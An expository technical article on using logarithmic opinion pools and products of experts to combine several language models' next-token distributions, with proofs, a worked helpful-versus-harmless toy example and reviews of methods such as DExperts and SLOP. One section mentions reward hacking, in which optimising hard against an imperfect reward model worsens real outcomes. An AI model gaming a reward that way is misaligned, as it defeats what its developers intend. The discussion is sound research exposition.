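# Logarithmic opinion pools and products of experts as foundations for decoding with several language models

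## Background: combining the next-token distributions of several models

A logarithmic opinion pool merges several probability distributions into one. For each outcome, it raises the probability from each distribution to the power of a weight and multiplies the results, then rescales these products so that they sum to one across outcomes. Statisticians have studied the rule since the 1960s as a way to combine expert judgments, and *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling* (Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2023) mentions uses ranging from engineering to wildlife conservation. The rule is now also used in text generation to combine the next-token distributions of two or more language models. The product of experts, a closely related method in machine learning, does not require the weights to sum to one.

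### From logits to text

A language model continues a text one token at a time. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. At each step the model takes in everything written so far and computes a number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be positive or negative, and only the differences between them matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

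P(x) = exp(z(x)) / Σ exp(z(y))

Here z(x) is the logit of token x, and the sum runs over every token y in the vocabulary. The result is a probability distribution over the next token.

Adding 5 to every logit would multiply the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, leaving the probabilities unchanged. A model's logits are therefore the logarithms of its probabilities plus a constant, which is what links logits to logarithmic pools. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) makes this constant explicit, showing that it depends on the preceding text but is the same for every candidate token.

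To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws an end marker. This procedure is called decoding. One variant, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Two others, top-k and nucleus sampling, first cut off the improbable tail of the distribution. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) point out in *DExperts* that this tail is unreliable enough to spoil fluent text. A decoding-time method changes how the program picks tokens without changing the models' parameters.

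### Why combine models at decoding time

The usual ways of tuning a language model on human feedback optimize a single measure of quality. But a dialogue system has to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and different users want different balances. Training a model for each one is impractical because the number of possible balances is unlimited. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs only one tuned model per objective, and there are often fewer than five objectives. At each step, the method adds the models' logits using chosen weights and picks the top token, so the balance can be changed by adjusting the weights. Shi, Chen and colleagues tested this on three models tuned for objectives such as safety, coding and general user preference. The best combination reduced toxicity on the Toxigen benchmark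 to nearly zero and improved scores on three tests of coding and reasoning by 7.9 to 33.3%.

Combining distributions can also steer a large model without finetuning it or having access to its weights. DExperts adds to the base model's logits those of an "expert" finetuned on non-toxic comments, and subtracts those of an "anti-expert" finetuned on toxic ones. Both can be much smaller than the base model. Liu and colleagues tested it on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with 25 continuations each. GPT-2 alone wrote at least one toxic continuation for 52% of the prompts, compared with about 12% when steered by the smallest expert and anti-expert. The steered text was less fluent, with perplexity rising from about 25 to 38 (lower is better). Toxicity was scored by an automatic classifier, and Liu and colleagues concede that such classifiers are far from accurate, but human raters also found the steered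 text less toxic. Because the method needs only the base model's output, it also worked on a version of GPT-3 that they could access only through an interface that returned the top 100 log-probabilities.

Steering of this kind has since become common, and *A Survey on Collaborating Small and Large Language Models* (2025) classifies it as safety-guided decoding. The survey distinguishes direct fusion, which takes a weighted sum of logits, from offset fusion, which adds the change that tuning made to a small model's logits. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) pairs a specialist model with a small safety-tuned "anchor" and lets the operator set one weight between 0 and 1. The anchor influences the opening positions of the reply, which matter most for safety, and the specialist generates the rest.

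Each model has to run at every step where it influences the combined distribution. The models also need a common vocabulary. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that token probabilities cannot be combined directly when models split text into tokens differently, and *ALIGNBEAM* needs a translation step between vocabularies for that reason. The formulas below assume a shared vocabulary.

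### Two pooling rules and one example

A pooling rule is a function that combines several probability distributions over the same outcomes into one. The input distributions are called its components. Here, the components are the next-token distributions p₁, …, pₙ of n language models, with non-negative weights w₁, …, wₙ that sum to one.

The linear pool, also known as a mixture, is the weighted arithmetic average:

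P(x) = w₁·p₁(x) + … + wₙ·pₙ(x)

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric average, renormalised:

P(x) = p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all outcomes. Dividing by Z makes the pooled probabilities sum to one, a step the linear pool does not need.

Adding weighted logits produces the second rule. The logit of token x in component i is log pᵢ(x) plus a constant, so the weighted sum of the logits is

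w₁·log p₁(x) + … + wₙ·log pₙ(x) + C

where C is the same for every token. Softmax then exponentiates. The sum of logarithms becomes the product p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ, the factor exp(C) cancels, and the division by the total supplies the Z. A developer who mixes logits with non-negative weights that sum to one is therefore using a logarithmic pool, whether or not the term is familiar. Shi and colleagues state the same equivalence for their method, and because they only want the top token they never have to compute Z. DExperts is a slightly different animal. Its exponents are 1 for the base model, α for the expert and −α for the anti-expert. They do sum to one, but the negative exponent keeps it out of the family of logarithmic pools, and Liu and colleagues present it as a product of experts.

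A toy case shows how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a user makes a risky request, and the first token of the reply must be one of three candidates. Model A, tuned for helpfulness, strongly favours "Sure", and Model B, tuned for harmlessness, favours "Sorry" equally strongly. Both assign probability 0.28 to "Generally", which might begin an answer that gives only general information. The two models have equal weights.

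| Token | Model A (helpful) | Model B (harmless) | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| "Sorry" | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| "Generally" | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.54 |

The linear column is a plain average. The logarithmic column starts from geometric averages. The geometric average of 0.70 and 0.02 is √0.014, or about 0.118, and that of 0.28 and 0.28 is 0.28. The three averages (0.118, 0.118 and 0.28) sum to about 0.517, and dividing each by that sum gives the figures in the table.

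So the two rules favour different tokens. Under the linear pool, "Sure" and "Sorry" tie for first place and "Generally" comes last. Under the logarithmic pool, "Generally" gets more than half of the probability, although neither model ranked it first. Greedy decoding would always start with "Generally" under the logarithmic pool, but under the linear pool it would have to break a tie between complying ("Sure") and refusing ("Sorry").

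*Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026) compares a mixture to a logical "or" and a product to a logical "and". A token can stay likely in the linear pool if just one component gives it a high probability, whereas the logarithmic pool requires that no component give it a very low one. If any component gives the token a probability of zero, the logarithmic pool rules it out.

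Both rules are in use. Chan and colleagues report that methods that first reconcile different vocabularies mostly then average probabilities, but in their own experiments the product and other consensus-seeking rules consistently did better. This is limited evidence for logarithmic pooling, because the experiments covered a range of text generation tasks and pooled the probabilities of whole strings, which differs considerably from deciding how a reply to a risky request should begin.

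### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The difference between the pools has a more exact description, which needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probability under P and the probability under Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence from P to Q is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It grows large when outcomes that are common under P are very unlikely under Q. It is not symmetric, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. In the toy case, with natural logarithms, the divergence from model A to the linear pool is 0.41, but from the linear pool to model A it is 0.80. The second is higher mainly because the pool gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.36 and model A gives it 0.02.

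*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows that the linear pool is the distribution P that minimizes the weighted average of KL(pᵢ‖P), and that the logarithmic pool does the same for KL(P‖pᵢ). In the toy example, the linear pool has the lower score on the first measure (0.41 against 0.55), and the logarithmic pool has the lower score on the second (0.66 against 0.80). Loosely, the linear pool avoids giving low probability to anything that a component considers likely, while the logarithmic pool avoids giving high probability to anything that a component considers unlikely. The second property seems more useful for a component that stands for harmlessness, but the arithmetic alone doesn't establish that it is.

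### The axiomatic method and where the rules came from

Statisticians and philosophers have mostly compared pooling rules by the axiomatic method. As Dietrich and List (2014) describe it in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, one writes down the properties, or axioms, that a good rule should have and then asks which rules satisfy them. The axioms may single out one rule or one family of rules. If several remain, the list needs another axiom, and if none does, an axiom has to be dropped.

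Their first example is unanimity preservation, the requirement that if all components are the same distribution, the pool is that distribution. Many rules satisfy it, including both of the pools above. If we also require that the pooled probability of any event depend only on the probabilities that the components give to that event, and there are more than two possible outcomes, only the linear pools remain, a result that Dietrich and List credit to Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981). The logarithmic pool fails this added requirement in the toy case. Both models give "Generally" a probability of 0.28, but the pool gives it 0.54 because the models disagree about the other two tokens. If they had agreed on those tokens too, the pool would have given "Generally" 0.28.

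Whether that failure is a defect or the main reason to use the rule depends on which properties one wants, and the literature proposes many. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, call their own set of axioms a wish list and warn that a rule can very rarely satisfy them all.

Dietrich and List trace the linear pool to Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace". In *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, Madansky (1964) proposed that a rational group should look to an outsider like a single Bayesian, someone who revises probabilities by Bayes' rule. This proposal led to the axiom of external Bayesianity, which requires that updating every component on the same evidence and then pooling give the same result as pooling and then updating. The axiom became the main argument for the logarithmic pool. By 1986, the literature was large enough for Genest and Zidek to review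 it with an annotated bibliography in *Combining Probability Distributions*. Machine learning had a different reason for multiplying probabilities. In *Products of Experts*, Hinton (1999) wanted to model complicated data with several simple models, each responsible for one constraint, so that the product would give a low probability to data violating any of the constraints. DExperts applied this idea to language model decoding in 2021, and the weighted logit sums of the following years are close variations on it.

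Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) point out in *Every pooling rule has its world* that the axioms characterise the pooling rules but do not determine which one is correct for a given way of producing the numbers. For two reports of 0.3 and 0.8 about the same yes/no question, the formulas they compare give results from 0.55 to 0.86. Averaging is correct if the reports describe alternative cases of which only one applies, while multiplying the odds is correct if they rest on independent evidence and a common starting point. In both situations the reports are probabilities that some claim is true, whereas Model B's 0.70 for "Sorry" reflects a disposition to refuse that developers trained into it. An axiom that is compelling for beliefs may therefore need a new defence before it applies to dispositions.

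## The logarithmic pool and the meaning of its weights

### The pool as the nearest compromise

The logarithmic pool minimises w₁·KL(q‖p₁) + … + wₙ·KL(q‖pₙ) over all distributions q, a property from which Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, derives its formula. A short proof begins by writing out the divergences. Because the weights sum to one, the terms in log q(x) merge into a single term:

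Σᵢ wᵢ·KL(q‖pᵢ) = Σₓ q(x)·[ log q(x) − Σᵢ wᵢ·log pᵢ(x) ]

The sum over i inside the brackets is the logarithm of the weighted geometric average of the components. That average equals Z·P(x), where P is the logarithmic pool and Z the overlap, so

Σᵢ wᵢ·KL(q‖pᵢ) = KL(q‖P) − log Z

Z does not depend on q, so q affects only KL(q‖P), which is zero when q equals P and positive otherwise. The pool is therefore the unique minimizer, and the minimum value is −log Z.

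The linear pool, written L here, solves the same problem with the divergences reversed:

Σᵢ wᵢ·KL(pᵢ‖q) = Σᵢ wᵢ·KL(pᵢ‖L) + KL(L‖q)

Again, only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals L. In *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues present both results and derive further pooling rules from other divergences.

### The overlap is at most one

Hölder's inequality puts a ceiling on Z. For non-negative weights that sum to one, it says that

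Σₓ p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ ≤ (Σₓ p₁(x))^w₁ · … · (Σₓ pₙ(x))^wₙ

The left side is Z. Each bracket on the right is the total probability of a single component, which is 1, so Z ≤ 1. Equality holds only if all components with positive weight are the same distribution. Carvalho and colleagues use the same inequality for continuous quantities, where the product's total could in principle be infinite, in which case the pool would not exist.

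In the example with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Generally", Z is about 0.52, and −log Z equals the divergence of 0.66 from the pool to the two models. Z also depends on the weights. It rises to 0.66 if Model B (harmless) has a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and to 1 if one model has all the weight. A developer could record Z at every decoding step to measure how much the models conflict, which takes little compute. The program would need to normalise each model's probabilities first, because the arbitrary constants in raw logits would distort Z.

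### Averaging log-odds

Z drops out of any comparison between two tokens, because it divides both probabilities. What remains is a weighted average of the components' log-odds:

log( P(x)/P(y) ) = Σᵢ wᵢ·log( pᵢ(x)/pᵢ(y) )

Model A makes "Sure" 2.5 times as likely as "Generally", a log-odds of 0.92. Model B makes it one-fourteenth as likely, a log-odds of −2.64. The models have equal weights, so the pool averages these to −0.86, making "Sure" about 0.42 times as likely as "Generally". The pool favors "Generally", as Model B does, because Model B's log-odds are further from zero.

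This sensitivity to extreme probabilities makes sense for forecasters. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, describe one expert who reports 0.1% and 99.9% for two outcomes and another who reports 50% for each. The logarithmic pool gives about 3% and 97%, and the linear pool about 25% and 75%. If the first expert's probabilities are trustworthy, 99.9% reflects strong evidence and 50% reflects none, so the result should be much closer to the first expert's report. Their second case resembles the three-token example. One expert gives outcome 1 a probability near zero, the other does the same for outcome 2, and both split the rest evenly between the remaining outcomes. The logarithmic pool gives outcome 3 a probability of 94.6%, which is what someone who believed both experts should conclude.

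"Generally" ranks first in the same way, but the justification does not apply here, because Model B's probability of 0.02 for "Sure" is not evidence that "Sure" is false.

### Why disagreement helps

Suppose there is a target distribution t that the pool ought to match, such as the true frequencies of the next word in some body of text. Heskes proves that the pool's divergence from the target is the weighted average of the components' divergences, minus a term for their disagreement:

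KL(t‖P) = Σᵢ wᵢ·KL(t‖pᵢ) − A,  where A = −log Z

Taking logarithms of the pool's definition gives log P(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ·log pᵢ(x) − log Z. Averaging both sides over outcomes drawn from t, and subtracting the result from the average of log t(x), proves the equation above. If the target is the pool itself, the left side of that equation is zero, so A = Σᵢ wᵢ·KL(P‖pᵢ), the weighted divergence from the pool to its components. A therefore measures how much the components disagree. *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023) uses this form to measure diversity in an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs are combined.

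Since Z is at most one, A is never negative, and the pool is never further from the target than the components are on average. The gain comes from renormalisation. When components disagree, their geometric averages sum to less than one, so dividing by Z scales up the average for every outcome, including the correct one. A doesn't depend on the target, so the gain is the same whichever outcome occurs. In the toy case, the models' average log loss (minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome) is 2.13 if the outcome is "Sure" and 1.27 if it is "Generally". The pool's losses are 1.47 and 0.61, an improvement of 0.66 both times. The linear pool improves on the average by 1.11 for "Sure" and by nothing for "Generally". Neyman and Roughgarden describe the general result that, under log loss, the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest possible improvement over trusting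 an expert picked at random.

Heskes's result generalises Krogh and Vedelsby's identity for squared error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) applies that identity to AI forecasts of yes/no questions: the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the forecasts minus their spread around that average. A related result splits the expected error of a single model trained on a random sample of data into noise, bias and variance. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) restates this result for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where the variance term measures how far individual models scatter around their common centre. Pooling many such models removes that scatter but leaves any bias they share. The linear pool is also never worse than the average component, though Heskes notes that the expression for its gain is much more complicated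 and harder to interpret.

More disagreement among the components does not always improve the pool. A component that differs from the others because it is wrong also raises the average divergence, and this rise can exceed the gain in A. In addition, the pool is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the average component, so it can do worse than the best one. Suppose the ideal reply to the risky request always begins with "Sorry". The pool's log loss is then 1.47, which is better than the average of 2.13 but much worse than the 0.36 of Model B alone.

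### Two meanings of a weight

Heskes introduces the weights to "indicate the reliability of each of the experts", and Carvalho and colleagues read them the same way. Work on aligning language models also uses non-negative weights that sum to one, but to represent how much each objective matters. In *Meta-Aligner* (2026), each weight gives the relative importance of an objective such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), the weights encode a user's relative preference over the objectives. *Merge and Guide* (2025) describes the simplest way to apply such preferences when merging tuned models, which is to set each model's combination weight equal to the user's preference weight.

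A reliability weight can be wrong, and a forecasting record can be used to check it. If the record shows that one weather model forecasts better than another, somebody who gave the two equal weights should revise them. An importance weight is a choice, so there is no forecasting record to check it against. Two developers with identical data can set different weights on harmlessness without either being wrong about the data.

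Importance weights do have an exact interpretation under one assumption about how developers made the components. Suppose they tuned every component from the same base model p₀, each to maximise its own reward rᵢ with a penalty λ for diverging from the base model. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, recall the known solution to this tuning problem, in which the probability of a reply y is proportional to p₀(y)·exp(rᵢ(y)/λ). Pooling such components logarithmically gives

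P(y) ∝ p₀(y)·exp( Σᵢ wᵢ·rᵢ(y) / λ )

The pooled model is exactly the one that tuning on the weighted sum of the rewards would have produced, so the weights act as exchange rates between rewards. This result assumes perfectly tuned models and pooling over whole replies. A pool that works token by token only approximates it.

Even so, the exchange rates presuppose a common scale. If a developer tuned the harmlessness model with half the penalty, its reward counts double in the exponent, and a nominal weight of 0.5 has twice the influence. In the toy case, "Generally" is the most probable token in the logarithmic pool when Model B's weight is between 0.26 and 0.74. A developer who sets this weight to 0.7, thinking that harmlessness matters more than twice as much as helpfulness, still gets "Generally" (0.48) ahead of "Sorry" (0.42) under greedy decoding. Now suppose that the base model gave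 all three tokens equal probability and that the developer had halved Model B's penalty. All of Model B's log-odds would double, and "Sorry" would take the lead at a weight of about 0.59, even though the developer's view of what matters had not changed.

*MATO* (2026) addresses a related difficulty, that some preferences may dominate during generation while others are neglected. Its method keeps a running estimate of how well the text so far serves each preference, then raises the weights of neglected preferences and lowers those of dominant ones. A parameter controls how closely the adjusted weights stick to those the user chose. This treats the user's weights as a starting point for reaching the desired balance, which seems more realistic than treating them as the balance itself. A theoretical drawback is that the usual characterisations of pooling rules assume fixed weights, as Koliander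 and colleagues point out, and so do not cover a rule that adapts its weights to the components' distributions.

### Estimating reliability

Without data on how the components perform, there is little basis for choosing the weights. Koliander and colleagues show that choosing them to bring the pool closest to all components gives equal weights if closeness is measured by the pool's own criterion, the unweighted average of KL(P‖pᵢ). Other criteria can give extreme weights. Carvalho and colleagues tried several on a case with four experts whose average estimates of a unit's survival probability were 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.70. Making the pool as spread out as possible put all the weight on the fourth expert, whose opinion was the vaguest. Minimising the sum of the reversed divergences, KL(pᵢ‖P), put 96% of the weight on the second.

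They propose instead a hierarchical prior, a probability distribution over the weights themselves, which Bayes' rule then updates on data. After nine survivals in ten trials, this gave average weights between 0.23 and 0.27 with one common prior (the Dirichlet distribution), and between 0.18 and 0.31 with a more flexible one (the logistic-normal). Every expert kept some weight, and the third, whose estimate matched the observed rate, received slightly more than the others. But the weights stay uncertain even with a great deal of data, because all the trials provide information about a single survival rate and so amount to roughly one test of the experts. In a simulation with three experts, ten thousand trials moved the estimates towards the right expert but still left a wide range of plausible weights.

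Weights are easier to estimate for language models because every token provides a new check on their predictions. *Test-Time Steering for Lossless Text Compression via Weighted Product of Experts* (2025) combines a language model with a much simpler statistical model and picks the weight with which the combination best predicts the data. A single data point and ten steps of optimisation were enough to find a nearly optimal weight. For larger ensembles, Heskes had proposed estimating each model's divergence from the data and the divergences between models, then finding the weights that minimise an approximation of the pool's error. This usually sets many weights to zero, which can reflect chance errors in the estimates. He therefore suggests repeating the calculation with about twenty perturbed versions of the estimates and averaging the resulting weights.

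Neyman and Roughgarden study how well an algorithm can learn the weights as it makes predictions. At each of T steps, the algorithm sets the weights, the experts report their probabilities, an outcome occurs, and the algorithm incurs the pool's log loss. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed weights in hindsight. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep the average regret per step close to zero. Suppose there are two experts and the algorithm gives the first at least half the weight. An adversary can have that expert assign probability e^(−T) to the outcome that then occurs, while the other assigns it one half. The pool's loss in that one step is at least about T/2. The second expert then predicts every later outcome perfectly, so the algorithm can never make up the difference.

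The result can be recovered by assuming that the experts are calibrated, meaning that whenever an expert gives an outcome a 10% chance, the outcome has a 10% chance given that report. A calibrated expert can still be uninformed, but it rarely assigns a tiny probability to something that happens. For such experts, Neyman and Roughgarden give an algorithm whose expected regret over T steps grows no faster than √T·log T, so the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. The bound still holds under some miscalibration, as long as no expert understates any probability by more than a constant factor. They cite evidence that neural networks trained on log loss tend to be calibrated, which makes the assumption plausible for pretrained models predicting text. The assumption is hard even to state for a model tuned to refuse. Model B gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.70, for example, but there is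 no independent event that should occur 70% of the time.

A model's reliability can sometimes be estimated without labelled answers. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, assume that each question has one true answer and that each model gives it with some unknown probability. They estimate those probabilities from the pattern of agreement among the models, then use them to weight a sum of the models' answer distributions, which is a linear rule rather than a logarithmic one. On 1,560 questions, nine small models combined this way scored 76.9%, 2.0 points above the best of them alone and about as well as the same rule with weights fitted to labelled answers. The method depends on the assumption that each question has one true answer. If it were applied to five models tuned for helpfulness and one tuned for harmlessness, it would probably rate the sixth as unreliable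 because it disagrees with the others.

### Calibration on trusted samples

Wang and colleagues come closest to the alignment setting. They address reward hacking, which arises because a reward model only approximates what developers want, so pushing hard towards replies it scores highly can make the real result worse. They combine language models and reward models in a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP, whose weights can be negative and need not sum to one. They choose the weights that maximise the average reward on a small number of prompts for which a trusted "gold" reward is available, then keep them fixed.

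The first experiment used multiple-choice science questions with images. The researchers paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles both images and text, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set from 0 to 100%. They calibrated the pool's two weights on 200 questions and tested on the other 4,041. LLaVA alone scored 63.4% when sampling and 66.1% when always choosing its most probable answer. Following the reward model alone gave whatever accuracy the researchers had set. The calibrated pool generally did better than either model alone. It relied almost wholly on the reward model when that model was accurate, and more on LLaVA when the reward model was mediocre. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, its weight became negative, because its choices were then evidence of which answers were wrong.

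In the second experiment, four small language models scored solutions to school mathematics problems. One of them wrote up to 200 candidate solutions per problem, all four rated each candidate by its average log-probability per token, and the weighted total determined the choice. The researchers again calibrated on 200 problems and tested on the remaining 1,119. They repeated the procedure with each model as the writer, which gave these weights:

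| Writer (accuracy alone) | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B (43.7%) | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B (44.1%) | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (63.6%) | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini (81.5%) | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

Phi-3.5-mini, the most accurate model, gets the largest weight in every row, as expected if the weights measure reliability. The pool tended to beat simpler ways of choosing among the candidates, such as picking the one a single model rated highest. When Phi-3.5-mini wrote the solutions itself, however, every method improved only slightly on its accuracy, and all the methods finished within a few percentage points of one another.

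The other columns are less consistent. Gemma's weight ranges from −9.44 to 4.65, depending on who wrote the candidates, so even a reliability weight describes how useful a component's ratings are alongside the others on a particular task, rather than a fixed property of the component. The experiments are a proof of concept with small models, and the second one ranks finished solutions, which is quite different from mixing probabilities at every token.

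### What calibration cannot decide

In both SLOP experiments, the gold reward was one for a correct answer and zero otherwise, so there was no trade-off between goals to settle. There is one when the components represent helpfulness and harmlessness. If the gold reward measures only helpfulness, calibration may well push the harmlessness model's weight to zero or below, as it did with the misleading reward model. If the gold reward combines the two, its designer has already decided how much harm offsets how much help, and calibration only finds the weights that implement that decision. Wang and colleagues warn that a misaligned calibration signal could amplify undesirable behaviour.

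The other methods have the same problem. Hierarchical priors need observations of the quantity that the experts disagree about, online learning needs outcomes, and Heskes's method needs a sample from the target distribution. A collection of model replies could provide these data, but only after someone judged which replies were good, and people who rank harmlessness differently would judge them differently. More data would make the estimate of one group's trade-off more precise but would not show that the trade-off was right.

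A developer can run the pool at several weights, count how often it answers dangerous requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, and choose between the results. This is probably better than picking 0.7 because harmlessness feels about twice as important, since a weight's effect depends strongly on the sharpness of the components. But the counts don't determine how many needless refusals are acceptable to prevent one dangerous answer.

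## Shared evidence: external Bayesianity

Suppose a developer fixes the pool's weights, then adds a harm classifier that scores every candidate token. The program can apply the scores to each model's distribution before pooling, or once to the pooled distribution. External Bayesianity requires both orders to give the same result. The logarithmic pool always meets this requirement. With the linear pool, the results can differ enough to change whether the reply begins as an answer or a refusal.

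### The axiom and its proof

In statistics, the new information is evidence about which outcome is true. A likelihood function L represents it by giving each outcome x a positive number, the probability of receiving this evidence if x is true. Dietrich and List imagine a panel of climate experts who learn that a revolutionary technology for capturing carbon is in use. The news is more likely to be true in worlds with low greenhouse gas concentrations, so L is higher for those worlds. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by L and renormalises:

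pᴸ(x) = p(x)·L(x) / Σ p(y)·L(y)

Only the ratios between the values of L matter, because a constant factor cancels. For a pooling rule T, the axiom is the equation

T(p₁ᴸ, …, pₙᴸ) = T(p₁, …, pₙ)ᴸ

for all components and every L. The left side updates each component before pooling, and the right side updates the pool. As Koliander and colleagues mention, the usual statement assumes that all probabilities are positive, which avoids degenerate cases.

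To prove that the logarithmic pool satisfies the equation, write mᵢ for the sum Σ pᵢ(y)·L(y) that renormalises component i. Updating the components and then pooling them gives a distribution proportional to

[p₁(x)·L(x)/m₁]^w₁ · … · [pₙ(x)·L(x)/mₙ]^wₙ

Each mᵢ is the same for every outcome, so the final renormalisation removes it. Collecting the powers of L leaves

p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ · L(x)^(w₁ + … + wₙ)

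Pooling first and updating afterwards gives the same product, but with L(x) raised to the power of one. The two results agree because the weights sum to one.

Only that last step uses the sum of the weights, and no step uses their signs. DExperts is therefore also externally Bayesian, despite its negative exponent. A plain product of two models is not, because its exponents sum to two and L counts twice. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) uses this count to explain why two equally treated inputs need exponents of one half. With those exponents, evidence that reaches only one of the inputs counts at half strength, so private evidence needs a different rule.

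The proof is shorter in logits. Adding log L(x) to every model's logits also adds log L(x) to their weighted average, because the weights sum to one.

### One harm score in two orders

In the toy case, let the classifier's scores be L = (0.1, 1, 1) for "Sure", "Sorry" and "Generally". Model A (helpful) starts with probabilities of 0.70, 0.02 and 0.28, and the scores change them to 0.19, 0.05 and 0.76. Model B (harmless) hardly moves, ending at 0.002, 0.71 and 0.29. With equal weights, the pools are:

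| Token | Logarithmic pool, either order | Linear pool, each model scored first | Linear pool, pooled first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| "Sorry" | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| "Generally" | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

With the same models, weights and scores, greedy decoding under the linear pool opens with "Generally" if the program applies the scores to each model before pooling, and with "Sorry" if it applies them after pooling.

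The discrepancy comes from the renormalising sums. Applying L to a linear pool gives

Σᵢ wᵢ·pᵢ(x)·L(x) / Σⱼ wⱼ·mⱼ = Σᵢ [ wᵢ·mᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼ·mⱼ ]·pᵢᴸ(x)

The right side is a linear pool of the updated components, with new weights proportional to wᵢ·mᵢ. Model A keeps 37% of its probability after scoring, and Model B keeps 98%. Pooling first therefore shifts the weights from 0.5 each to 0.27 for Model A and 0.73 for Model B, whereas scoring each model first leaves them equal.

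### Shared filters in a decoder

The same arithmetic applies to anything that multiplies probabilities by one fixed set of numbers, including a harm score, which isn't evidence in the statisticians' sense because no next token is the "true" one. A shared classifier's scores can multiply probabilities this way, as can a reward tilt, the factor exp(r(x)/λ) familiar from tuned models, here applied to single tokens. With a logarithmic pool, the developer can apply either one before or after pooling, whichever is more convenient.

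The developer must not apply the classifier to both the individual models and the pool. If every model's provider has already built it in, the pool contains it at full strength, and applying it again would cut the odds of "Sure" a hundredfold instead of tenfold. If only one of two equally weighted models has it, the pooled odds fall only about threefold.

Hard constraints do not require the weights to sum to one. A ban sets L to zero for forbidden tokens and to one for the rest, and raising zero or one to any positive power changes nothing. Dietrich (2019), in *A theory of Bayesian groups*, proves a corresponding result for yes/no evidence, in which the weights of a geometric rule may have any sum, provided none is negative and at least one is positive. A list of banned words therefore has the same effect before or after a plain product of experts, while a graded harm score does not. With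 negative exponents, if a DExperts-style program bans a token in every model, it has to subtract minus infinity from minus infinity, which is undefined, so the ban should come after the models are combined.

The axiom does not cover some common filters, such as top-k sampling, because they depend on the distribution they act on. The same instruction can therefore remove different tokens from different models. If the program keeps the two most probable tokens of each model before pooling, Model A loses "Sorry", Model B loses "Sure", and the logarithmic pool gives "Generally" a probability of 1. If the program pools first and then keeps two tokens, breaking the tie at random, "Generally" gets 0.70.

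Every model also has to apply the scores to the same outcomes. *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* shows that when outcomes are merged, the effective likelihood of the merged outcome depends on the prior probabilities of the outcomes within it. If we merge "Sure" and "Generally" into a single outcome, "answer", the harm scores multiply "answer" by 0.36 for Model A, which puts most of its answering probability on "Sure", and by 0.94 for Model B. The proof no longer applies because the two models are no longer updated with the same likelihood.

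### How many rules pass the test

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain regularity conditions the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule. Faria and Smith (1997), in *Conditionally externally Bayesian pooling operators in chain graphs*, state these conditions: the outcomes form a continuum, no single component determines the result on its own, and, apart from renormalisation, the pooled density at a point depends only on the components' densities at that point, through the same function at every point. Because a vocabulary is finite, the theorem does not strictly cover decoding.

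Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, went further and characterised the whole class of externally Bayesian rules. In Faria and Smith's restatement, the pooled value at x may now depend on x itself as well as on the components' values there, and the outcomes must divide into at least four sets that are not negligible. (Any real vocabulary is large enough, though the toy case, with three tokens, is not.) The rules that pass then have the form

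P(x) ∝ g(x) · p₁(x)^w₁ · … · pₙ(x)^wₙ

where g is a fixed, bounded, positive function and the weights sum to one but may be negative. In a decoder, g amounts to a permanent bias on certain tokens' logits.

Unanimity preservation removes g. If every component is the same distribution p, the formula gives a distribution proportional to g(x)·p(x), which equals p only if g is constant. The condition still allows negative weights, because exponents of 2 and −1 turn two copies of p back into p. *Composite Bayesian inference* (Roche, 2019) excludes negative weights by separately requiring that if every component assigns one outcome a lower probability than another, the pool should not reverse their order.

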